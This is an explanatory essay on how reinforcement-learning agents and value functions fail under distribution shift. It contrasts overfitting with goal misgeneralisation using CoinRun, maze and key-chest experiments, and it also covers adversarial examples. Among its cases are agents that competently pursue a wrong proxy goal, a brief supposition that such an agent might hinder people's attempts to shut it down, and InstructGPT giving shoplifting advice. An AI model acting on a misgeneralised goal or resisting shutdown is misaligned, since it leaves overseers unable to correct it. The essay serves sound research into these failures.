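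High regret in deployment does not show what kind of shift caused it. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) distinguish further between kinds of shift. One of their models predicted whether people had jobs, with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. The drop could have three causes. Maryland might have more people of kinds that were in the training data but are hard to predict, people with the same characteristics might have different chances of employment there, or Maryland might have kinds of people who were rare or absent in the training data. To separate these causes, they compare the model's errors in the two states on the kinds of people common to both.

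Misgeneralisation, as defined here, involves unfamiliar inputs, such as unfamiliar people. It does not include the case where a robot's old value is wrong because the warehouse floor is now wet, since there a familiar situation has a different outcome. Sometimes the classification depends on what the function receives as input. A coin in cell 3 is a new input for a network that receives the whole corridor, but for a network that receives only the agent's cell number, cell 4 is a familiar input with a different outcome.

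### The more-data test

Economists have long distinguished errors caused by a small sample from errors that remain at any sample size. Manski (1992), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, calls the second kind identification problems and studies them by asking what a researcher could conclude from an unlimited sample. His first example is extrapolation, which means predicting the outcome for an input when that input and anything close to it have zero probability of appearing in the data. Changing the true outcome for such an input would not change the distribution of the data. If training never places the coin in cell 3, its value from cell 4 could be 9, 5.31 or 900 without affecting the training returns.

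Assuming that the true function is continuous doesn't help, because continuity implies that nearby inputs have similar values but doesn't specify how near the inputs must be. Extrapolation needs a stronger assumption about the whole function, such as that it is linear. A statistical test can detect a failure of this assumption where there are data, but Manski writes that a failure where there are none is "inherently not detectable". In that case, researchers can only judge which function is more plausible or collect new data where the candidates disagree.

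One way to tell whether an error in a value function comes from overfitting or misgeneralisation is to ask whether unlimited further data from the same source would remove it. If so, the cause is overfitting. If the error would remain even though the function fits the training distribution well, the cause is misgeneralisation.

As in the five-cell column, averaging more runs brings the corridor table's error at cell 9 down towards the minimum, so that error comes from overfitting. But if the table has one entry per cell and the coin never moves, then with unlimited data the averages converge to the wall function, 10 × 0.9ᵈ, where d is the distance to the wall. This function still sends the agent the wrong way when the coin is in cell 3.

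The test requires the function to fit its training distribution because other errors also persist with unlimited data. Fu, Kumar and colleagues' small networks stayed inaccurate even with exact targets for every state and action, which is a failure to fit the data rather than to generalise from it. In reinforcement learning, "the same source" must mean the same environment and the same data-collecting policy, because an agent that keeps learning while its policy changes will visit new states, and these may supply the evidence that the earlier data lacked.

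Training data often contain a few inputs that distinguish the candidate functions. Suppose the coin lies away from the wall in one training episode in 100 and in every deployment episode. Unlimited data would distinguish the two functions, but a practical training run might not. Agarwal and Zhang assume that no input is more than B times as likely in deployment as in training. They prove a limit on their training method's regret that includes a term proportional to B/√n, where n is the number of examples. Making that term equally small takes 10,000 times as many examples when B = 100 as when B = 1. If deployment contains inputs that are absent from training, no finite B exists and the guarantee does not apply.

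Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a related result about policies in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and call a level distinguishing if an agent can lose a substantial part of its return by pursuing the proxy there. If a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average return. A training process that stops within ε of the best possible average return can therefore produce such a policy if α is no larger than ε. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and whether it does depends on the inductive bias, which the theorem leaves out.

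Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict how much data a network needs before it abandons a simple proxy. They treat learning as compression. A function costs L bits to describe, and its imperfect predictions cost another D bits per training example, so with N examples the total is L + N × D. A more complex function becomes the cheaper choice once N exceeds

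(L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

If the complex function takes 1,000 extra bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch happens at 10,000 examples. If it saves only 0.001 bits per example, the switch happens at a million. In the corridor, both functions predict the training returns equally well, so the saving is zero and the switch never happens, however much data there is.

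Marty and colleagues tested the formula on networks trained to classify images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the colour of the digit was an easy but less reliable clue than its shape, and with more data the networks switched from colour to shape. In another, small watermarks predicted the training labels better than shape did, but only for a network that had learned many separate patterns. Reliance on shape rose at first and then fell as the growing dataset made the watermarks worth learning. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across all the settings.

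More data from the same source can therefore make misgeneralisation worse. For example, a larger set of skin lesion images with the ink marks could make a network more likely to use the marks. The formula explains less about why one feature is simpler than another, since the researchers measured a feature's complexity by how many examples a network needed to learn it. They also used cleanly separable features and a classification task, so it is an open question whether the switching points would be as predictable for a value function with bootstrapped targets.

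Because the data do not settle such choices, people often fall back on simplicity. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (2026), Manski writes that he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He would rather keep every hypothesis that fits the data and well-supported assumptions, and report the range of their predictions. For an agent in cell 4 with the coin in cell 3, the two functions' predictions range from 5.31 to 9. The functions also imply different directions to walk, and only an episode with the coin away from the wall could show which is right.

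## Cases where the two are hard to tell apart

The more-data test depends on what counts as the same source of data. In the corridor example this was obvious, because every training episode used the same corridor with the coin in the same cell. Other tasks allow several reasonable definitions of the source, and the same error can be overfitting under one definition and misgeneralisation under another.

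### Failure on new game levels

An agent that has practised on a few levels of a video game often fails on new ones. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured this with CoinRun, the game that the corridor simplifies. The agent starts at the far left and gets its only reward for reaching a coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle ends the episode. A program generates the levels. The researchers trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps on fixed sets of these levels, then tested them on newly generated ones. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agents solved.

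| Training levels | Average steps per level | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,560,000 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 512,000 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 64,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | about 130 | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

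When trained on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of new ones, despite more than two million training steps per level. In a maze game, the gap between training and new levels closed more slowly. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones, and the difference disappeared only at 128,000 mazes. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the experiment to 16 games in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

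When an agent trained on 100 generated levels fails on a new one, whether the failure is misgeneralisation or overfitting depends on what counts as a data point. If each state is a data point, the data come from play on the 100 training levels. The failure is then misgeneralisation, because unlimited further play on those levels would not prepare the agent for a new one. The failure is overfitting if each level is a data point drawn from the level generator, because training on more levels removes the error. "Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning", which introduced CoinRun, takes the second view and measures overfitting by the gap in performance between training and test levels.

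The second view is better when a generator exists. States from one level share a layout, so counting them as independent samples exaggerates the evidence. The size of the exaggeration can be seen in the statistical limit on the generalisation gap, √(ln(K/δ)/2n). With a million candidate policies (K) and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.0002 if n is the 256 million steps and 0.29 if n is the 100 levels. The researchers observed a gap of 0.33. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so neither figure is a real prediction, but the one based on levels is much closer to the observed gap. These experiments scored whole agents rather than their critics, but the same count applies to a critic, because its training data covers only 100 layouts however many returns it has fitted.

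The classification changes when the levels don't come from a generator. Suppose a game has ten hand-made levels and a different designer later adds an eleventh. More data from the same source can then only mean more play on the ten levels, so failure on the eleventh is misgeneralisation. The 16-game study includes a case in between, in which some agents trained on one fixed sequence of levels, where finishing a level led to the next and failing ended the episode. The agents became competent on the first several levels of most games, but tests with the levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. They had overfitted to a sample of one from all possible sequences, but no amount of further play on that sequence would have helped.

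Closing the gap does not remove the corridor's ambiguity, since the CoinRun generator always puts the coin at the far right.

### Inputs that training almost never includes

Suppose the coin in the corridor lies away from the wall in one training episode in a million, instead of one in 100. Unlimited data would still favour the coin function, but a run of 10,000 episodes has a 1% chance of including any such episode. Reaching a 95% chance takes about three million episodes, and a single example may not be enough to change what the network learns.

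The sizes of the errors suggest that this is misgeneralisation, although the more-data test, taken literally, classifies it as overfitting. With the agent in cell 4 and the coin in cell 3, the wall function's excess squared error is 13.6. Situations like this are so rare in training that they add only about 0.00001 to the expected error there. If deployment always looks like this, the expected excess error is the full 13.6, and almost all of it comes from the change in distribution. Misgeneralisation is therefore the more useful name when removing an error would take more data than anyone could collect. Stating how much data that is still helps, because a shortage of a few thousand episodes is a much smaller problem than a shortage of a few billion.

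Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid world where an agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster. If the agent carries a shield, the collision instead destroys both the shield and the monster, so shields are valuable only while monsters remain. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples.

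The short episodes did contain the relevant information, since the agent sometimes ate apples and never received a reward for picking up a shield. More 25-step episodes might eventually have corrected the error, but the researchers did not test this. They instead trained an agent on 100-step episodes, in which it encountered situations without monsters, and it behaved almost identically to one trained on 200-step episodes. Changing the training distribution fixed the error, which supports calling it misgeneralisation.

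Rare errors can also occur without any distribution shift. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. After a million training points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples, so its error rate was very probably below 3 in 10 million. Yet its boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid that cut through the spheres in places, so some points on each sphere were on the wrong side. This is overfitting, because the misclassified points belong to the training distribution and more data would presumably correct the boundary. The errors are almost harmless on average, but they become harmful when someone searches for them, because the search produces a new distribution made up largely of errors.

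### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that an image altered to fool one network often fools others. This counts against the obvious explanation, that the network has overfitted and the attacker exploits its quirks, because it would be odd for separately trained networks to have the same quirks.

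Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change can reverse. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let a feature f be a function of the image x with an average of zero. The feature is useful if

E[ y f(x) ] > 0

and robust if it stays useful when an attacker adds the worst small change δ to each image:

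E[ min over δ of y f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using such features, because they improve its accuracy on new images from the same distribution.

To test this, the researchers took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and altered each one so that a trained network put it in a different class. For example, the network might classify an altered picture of a dog as a cat, even though it still looked like a dog. They labelled each picture with its new class, trained a new network on only these images, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the alterations had only exploited accidents in the first network's sample, the new network should have done no better than chance (10%). It reached 63.3% when the researchers had chosen the new classes at random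 and 43.7% when they had always moved each class to the same other class, compared with 95.3% for normal training.

The lower of the two scores is the stronger evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discussion and Author Responses* that an attack towards a random class can add a faint trace of that class's visible features, and a new network might learn from it. With a fixed change of class, the visible features consistently point to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on them would do badly on ordinary photographs.

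In a response to the original paper, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others, and found that a new network could not learn a good classifier from them. He also built an artificial dataset on which standard networks became vulnerable only when they overfitted or the labels contained errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept that overfitting can produce adversarial examples, but argue that removing it would not be enough to eliminate them, because the useful but fragile features would remain.

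Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, estimated how common each kind is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more that differed only in their random seeds. If an altered image barely changed the average output of the other four, they counted it as a "bug" in the attacked network. Bugs made up a smaller share of successful attacks when larger alterations were allowed. On CIFAR-10, by the study's loosest threshold, the share was 39.6% when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 3 steps out of 255, 14.5% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps. Networks trained only on images designed to exploit bugs scored 11.3% and 7.8% on ordinary photographs, which is about chance.

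A bug in this sense may reflect underspecification rather than overfitting. All five networks learned the same task by the same procedure, so a flaw that only one of them has must depend partly on its random seed, and D'Amour and colleagues treated such dependence as a sign of underspecification. Settling the matter would require training on much larger samples to see whether the bugs become rarer.

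Attacks that exploit non-robust features are easier to classify as misgeneralisation. The features predict well on the training distribution but fail on the altered images, and more ordinary photographs would only add evidence that the features are useful. As with the ink marks on the skin lesions, the data favoured the wrong function.

The underlying mechanism is still in dispute. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that a major cause may be superposition, in which a network packs more features into a representation than it has dimensions. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this with the earlier account: training on adversarial examples makes a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to pack. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential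 misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation. They found that the images a standard network confidently puts in one CIFAR-10 class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while natural images of a class occupy about 20. Almost any image is therefore close to one the network would classify as a cat. Most of the images the network confidently puts in a class look like noise and have no counterpart in the training data, so on this account too the error is largely misgeneralisation.

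A value function can rely on fragile features for the same reason, although none of these experiments involved one. In a game, an opponent can steer play towards positions that the value function misjudges, as in the attacks on Go programs, so it may not need to alter the input.

### Agents that never stop learning

Shah and colleagues argue that training and deployment remain distinct even when an agent keeps learning for as long as it acts. At any moment, the training data are everything the agent has experienced so far, and its next action is a test.

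In one example, an agent in a grid world earns reward by chopping down trees. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best policy is to chop less when they are scarce. At first the agent moved at random and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees, and every improvement in its chopping brought more reward. This experience fitted the goals of chopping sustainably and chopping as fast as possible equally well, because the agent could not yet chop fast enough for the two goals to require different behaviour. As it grew more skilful, it cut down every tree in most copies of the environment and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained.

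The failure was misgeneralisation, even though the agent learned the right policy after more training, because the new data came from a different distribution. Unlimited experience with the clumsy policy would still have contained mostly full groves. The bare groves that exposed the mistake appeared only once the policy became skilful, and continual learning then allowed the agent to correct it, which made the failure temporary.

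Continual learning can correct a value function only if the agent survives its errors and can still reach the states where better decisions would matter. When Shah and colleagues changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all of them were gone, the agent still destroyed them all, and nothing it learned afterwards could bring them back.

### Objections to the word

In 2023 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* that the term "misgeneralization" conflates different problems. He imagines two AIs that make people happy during training by telling jokes and buying flowers. One pursues a concept of happiness that differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it is powerful enough, it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The other acted kindly because of a balance among goals other than happiness, such as a desire for energy and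 memory, and that balance shifts in deployment.

Soares thinks the word "misgeneralisation" is misleading in both cases, especially that of the shifting balance, because that AI had no concept of happiness to extend wrongly. He makes the same point about the comparison with evolution, since the primates that invented condoms never had genetic fitness as a goal and so can't have misgeneralised it. He also worries that a single label makes the problems easier to dismiss. People may assume that a smarter AI will understand what we mean by happiness. He agrees that it probably will, but understanding the concept would not make the AI pursue it.

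Steven Byrnes replied that he uses "generalisation" neutrally, to mean that an agent receives updates in some situations and then acts in others, and that the "mis" expresses the programmer's view of the result. A commenter named Joe answered that the word still suggests a natural, correct way to generalise, and offered "malgeneralisation" for an outcome that people merely dislike. Byrnes pointed out that programmers often say their software did the wrong thing, meaning that it didn't do what they had planned. Joe accepted that usage as legitimate but still found it unhelpful. He also had doubts about his own alternative because it could sound like an accusation of malice.

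Another commenter defended the term by defining a goal as whatever an observer can ascribe to a system to predict its behaviour. On this view, goal misgeneralisation requires no concept inside the system. A researcher on the original CoinRun study of goal misgeneralisation objected to the opiate example instead. If training really rewards happiness produced in that way, the agent is doing well on its objective, and the fault lies in the reward.

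Soares's main objection is weak for value functions. A value function gives a number for every input, and the reward, environment and policy together determine the correct number. Once the coin moves, the wall function gives the wrong number, whether or not the network contains any concept of a coin. The opiate case is also easier to describe, because a value function that correctly predicts a badly chosen reward has not misgeneralised.

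Another commenter on the post argues that most training objectives make no sense outside the kind of data that defines them, so perfect generalisation does not exist. Game code defines the reward wherever the coin is placed, but a reward based on people's ratings has no definite value for an answer that nobody could judge. Someone has to decide what the reward for such an answer should be before the value estimate can be called wrong.

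### Overfitting to a distribution

One could drop the word "misgeneralisation" and call the wall function overfitted to its training distribution. Some researchers already talk this way. The 2018 CoinRun paper describes earlier work in which agents "overfit to a particular training distribution" and failed when the difficulty settings changed.

Calling misgeneralisation a form of overfitting has a formal justification, which extends the argument about levels. A state belongs to a level, a level comes from a generator, and the generator can itself be treated as a draw from a larger collection of generators. Misgeneralisation is then overfitting to a sample of one generator. But with n = 1, a million candidate functions and δ = 0.05, the bound on the generalisation gap is 2.9, which rules out nothing because the errors lie between 0 and 1. There is also usually no real collection of generators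 to sample from, so "more data" has no practical meaning until someone decides which other environments matter.

Using one name for both problems could also lead people to choose the wrong remedy. A common response to overfitting is to push the network towards simpler functions, which helps against memorised returns. But the wall function is simpler than the coin function, so the same remedy might make the network more likely to learn the wall function.

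Even the term "misgeneralisation" can be too broad. Soares criticises *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) for mixing different problems under one heading, but the paper does distinguish an agent that becomes incompetent in new conditions from one that competently pursues the wrong goal. It considers an agent that plans using learned models of reward and of how the environment changes. A better environment model should make the agent less clumsy in new conditions, but if the reward model is biased, better planning takes the agent more reliably to the wrong outcome. In the corridor, an agent that follows the wall function but often stumbles may step onto the coin in cell 3 by accident, while an agent that never stumbles will walk away from it every time.

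## Wrong goal or lost competence in the CoinRun experiments

Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, argued that robustness has two separate dimensions, the agent's capabilities and the match between its goal and the intended one. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent may lose competence, or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. Robustness is usually measured as a single number, the drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions, which can look the same for both failures. Improving only the agent's capabilities can do harm, since a competent agent with the wrong goal might, for example, hinder people's attempts to shut it down.

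Mikulik admitted there was no obvious way to measure either dimension. In the comments, one reader described a robot that plans by search and does badly in a new setting because the search can't find a good plan. Anyone who assumed the robot planned perfectly would infer from its movements that it had a strange goal. The same behaviour can therefore look like lost competence or a wrong goal, depending on what the observer assumes about the planning. The reader thought people could still distinguish the two in practice, for instance by checking whether fine-tuning fixes the failure.

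Shah and colleagues later built this kind of test into their definition. They call a model capable of a task in some setting if tuning it to do the task well there would be quick compared with learning from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it achieves the goal without tuning. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when, in the new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The definition does not require the model to represent any goal internally.

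One of their experiments produced both failures in the same agent. In a simulated 3D world, the agent earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and penalties for visiting them in the wrong order. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, which learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is lost competence. When they replaced the bot with one that visited the spheres in the worst possible order, the agent still steered well around obstacles but pursued the wrong goal by following the new bot, and it scored far worse than a random policy. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake.

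Their other examples go beyond reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with two unknown variables. The model then handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering, as if its goal were to ask at least one question. In another example, a program learned a customer's flight preferences from her past choices. Her true weights for price, stops and night flights were −1, −5 and −3. The program learned 1, −5 and 2, which fitted her choices equally well because she had always chosen the non-stop flight. It then booked her an expensive night flight.

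InstructGPT is a further but doubtful case. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have learned to be informative from harmless questions and extended this to harmful ones. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice, in which case the fault lay in the reward.

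### Goal-seekers and fixed policies

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation from behaviour alone. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward in the test environment and goal-seeking explains its behaviour there better than a fixed rule does. The second condition comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg's *Agents and Devices* (2018). They describe a device by the rule that turns its inputs into outputs and an agent by the function it optimises, and use Bayes' rule to decide which description is more probable.

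The calculation starts with a trajectory, τ, which is a record of what the policy did in one episode. For each possible reward function R, one works out how probable τ would be if the policy were pursuing R. The results are then averaged, with each reward function weighted by its prior probability η(R):

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

The same calculation for every possible fixed policy d gives

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

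The policy counts as goal-directed if p_agent is larger than p_device on average over its test trajectories. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each goal R is proportional to p(τ | R) η(R).

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid of squares. Every accessible square was equally likely to be the goal. The goal-seekers headed for their goal but sometimes moved at random. The devices detected only the type of square in front of them, such as a wall or the goal, and responded by a fixed rule, but they also sometimes moved at random. In the first two columns of numbers, a lower value means a better explanation.

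| Behaviour | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, policy reaches it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, policy goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved, policy wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, policy reaches it | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The misgeneralising policy's behaviour was about eight million times as probable under goal-seeking as under the fixed rules. The incompetent policy's behaviour was about 14 times as probable under the fixed rules as under goal-seeking. The formula can separate clear cases, but the researchers generated all four behaviours by hand to imitate the different outcomes, so the check doesn't show that trained networks can be classified as clearly.

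The researchers also note that it is generally hard to choose a useful prior over goals, that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments, and that systems of several agents don't fit naturally into the division between agents and devices. For their video games they instead proposed a plausible goal for each agent and compared it with the agent's behaviour. In CoinRun, the learned behaviour is roughly to press right and jump when something is in the way. A fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of the agent might describe this behaviour quite well, so under some priors the formula could classify the agent in the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation as a device.

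Others have questioned both conditions. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that the definition never specifies what counts as low reward. They propose judging whether performance is harmful by comparing the result with what would have happened if nobody had deployed the agent. By that standard, the CoinRun agent does no harm, because the reward would be zero without it and the game has no penalties. The agent that followed the bad partner does harm, because it collects penalties that would not have occurred without it.

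*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) raises the more basic objection that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, so it may be impossible even in principle to separate agents from non-agents by their behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) instead treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree. For each level of success at a given goal, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level, then measures how accurately the best predictor among these policies predicts what the system does.

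### CoinRun with the coin moved

In the main experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million steps. The coin was worth 10 points and was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. With so many levels, the agents couldn't do well just by memorising routes through a few of them.

In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin. Its competence had carried over to the new levels, and its apparent goal was to move right.

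An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin is often on the way. The researchers therefore estimated how often an agent would collect an invisible coin. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this estimate implied, so seeing the coin may have influenced them somewhat. Shah and colleagues found less sign of this when they repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm, a network with memory and ten random seeds. Their agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

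*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes another replication. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so the agent's score is weak evidence that it was partly seeking the coin. With so many levels the difference is too large to be chance, but the researchers suggest that the agent was just better at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck. They also saw it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They scored the test differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of percentages are not comparable.

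The same study provides some evidence that the agent was capable of pursuing the intended goal, in Shah and colleagues' sense. The researchers, some of whom worked for the company Aligned AI, used its proprietary algorithm to derive two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person chose the coin reward. After 100,000 more training steps with that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The extra training was a two-thousandth of the original amount, which suggests that the agent already had most of the skills it needed.

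A little variety in the coin's position during training helped a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test, and more randomisation helped further. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level, and those agents learned to find the coin anywhere in a level.

The 2% figure does not apply to every task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simplified versions of related tasks and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal required different behaviour. With ordinary training, agents kept misgeneralising until that share reached about 10% in two of the tasks and about 1% in the third.

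### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues produced similar failures in other games. In one maze game, the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the agent still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The agent kept relying on location when the researchers varied the cheese's position within a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large.

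In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random place, so the agent could not learn to find it by position. The agent was then tested with a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This was a mistake only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and the training rewards were consistent with both goals.

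Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, turned this choice into a much larger experiment. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, some of them in two stages with a different object in each. They then tested every agent on all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects. To see whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

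P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Training had not required the agents to be consistent across pairs. The result supports describing their behaviour in terms of goals, although the test didn't compare that description with one based on fixed rules.

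Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of the earlier result with the gem. Both studies used convolutional networks and PPO, so the preference seems to depend on details such as the particular objects, and neither study supports a general rule. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked, so an agent's latest task is not enough to predict what it will pursue.

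To make such predictions, they fitted a simple model to 298 agents, including some that had trained with a distracting object in the maze. The model had 57 adjustable numbers in total across all the agents. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. Its predictions were imperfect, and the experiments covered one type of network in one kind of maze, with one random seed per agent.

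In Langosco and colleagues' remaining game, opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and in the test the ratio was reversed. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

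This example is close to a pure error of value. With plenty of chests, almost every key leads to a reward, so a high value for keys is accurate. With ten keys and five chests, five of the keys are worth nothing. An agent that learns a fixed value for keys, regardless of how many chests are left, will do well in training and overvalue keys in the test. However, the researchers inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour and examined the value function only in CoinRun.

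### What the critic valued

In these agents, the actor and the critic shared a convolutional network that processed the image, and each had its own layers on top. Only the actor chooses moves, so the test with the moved coin gives little evidence about the critic. Langosco and colleagues therefore recorded the critic's output for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without.

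The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The researchers also mapped how strongly each pixel affected the estimate. The wall at the end stood out at least as much as the coin, although such maps are hard to interpret and the coin may have had some effect.

The critic should have taken the coin into account even though its actor ignored it and a value function depends on the policy. The misgeneralising actor keeps moving right and earns nothing at the end of a level if the coin isn't there, so the correct value in that position is close to zero, but the critic's estimates were highest there. An actor moving right also has a better chance of touching a coin ahead of it than one it has already passed, so the coin's position should affect the value.

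The next test showed that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies. In ordinary levels, "move right" and "go to the wall" lead to the same place, because the wall stops the agent. The researchers made the wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would have been in training. If the actor had been heading for the states that the critic valued most, it would have stopped there or come back after passing through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

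The critic had never seen the far side of the wall, so its lower estimates there may just be its response to an unfamiliar image, and they don't show that it had learned anything specific about walls. The result for the actor is clearer, because the wall no longer blocked its way and the actor showed no tendency to stay.

### Why an actor and its critic can learn different proxies

Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. A likely reason is that they have to learn different things from the same experience. Moving right is a good choice almost everywhere in the training levels, just as one direction is correct in every cell of the corridor during training, so an actor can do well without recognising the end of a level. A critic can't predict returns that way, because returns depend on how much of the level is left.

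Most of that dependence probably comes from the obstacles. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.999, a coin 100 steps away is still worth about 9 of its 10 points, so distance alone changes the value very little. But the agent could lose the coin altogether at each remaining obstacle. The end of the level is a good sign that the danger is over, and in training the coin is there too.

The researchers describe the actor's goal as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", meaning that the actor learned an imperfect version of what the critic had learned. The critic had a large influence on the actor's training. The learning target blended the critic's estimates with observed rewards, using λ = 0.95. The critic's estimates for later states therefore had 64% of the weight in the target for a state 21 steps before the coin, and 95% for a state 60 steps before it.

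But the experiment doesn't show that the critic's proxy caused the actor's. In the training levels, the wall and the coin were always together, so a critic that valued the wall could give accurate estimates. A critic that valued the coin would have given nearly the same estimates and therefore nearly the same advantages. The actor would have learned to move right with either critic, apart from any effect through the shared network. This supports the researchers' remark that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the true value function.

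More recent work supports the idea that actors and critics need different information. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO agents whose actor and critic shared a network with agents that had a separate network for each. They measured how much information the networks' internal features contained about various aspects of the game. The table shows how these measurements changed when the networks were separate.

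| What the features reveal | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action linked two successive states | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two states are successive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features became more informative about actions, and the critic's features became more informative about how the game changes over time. Garcin and colleagues explain this with the example of an assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects parts and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective one. To choose well, the actor only needs information about whether the current part is defective, but the value that the critic estimates also depends on the parts still to come.

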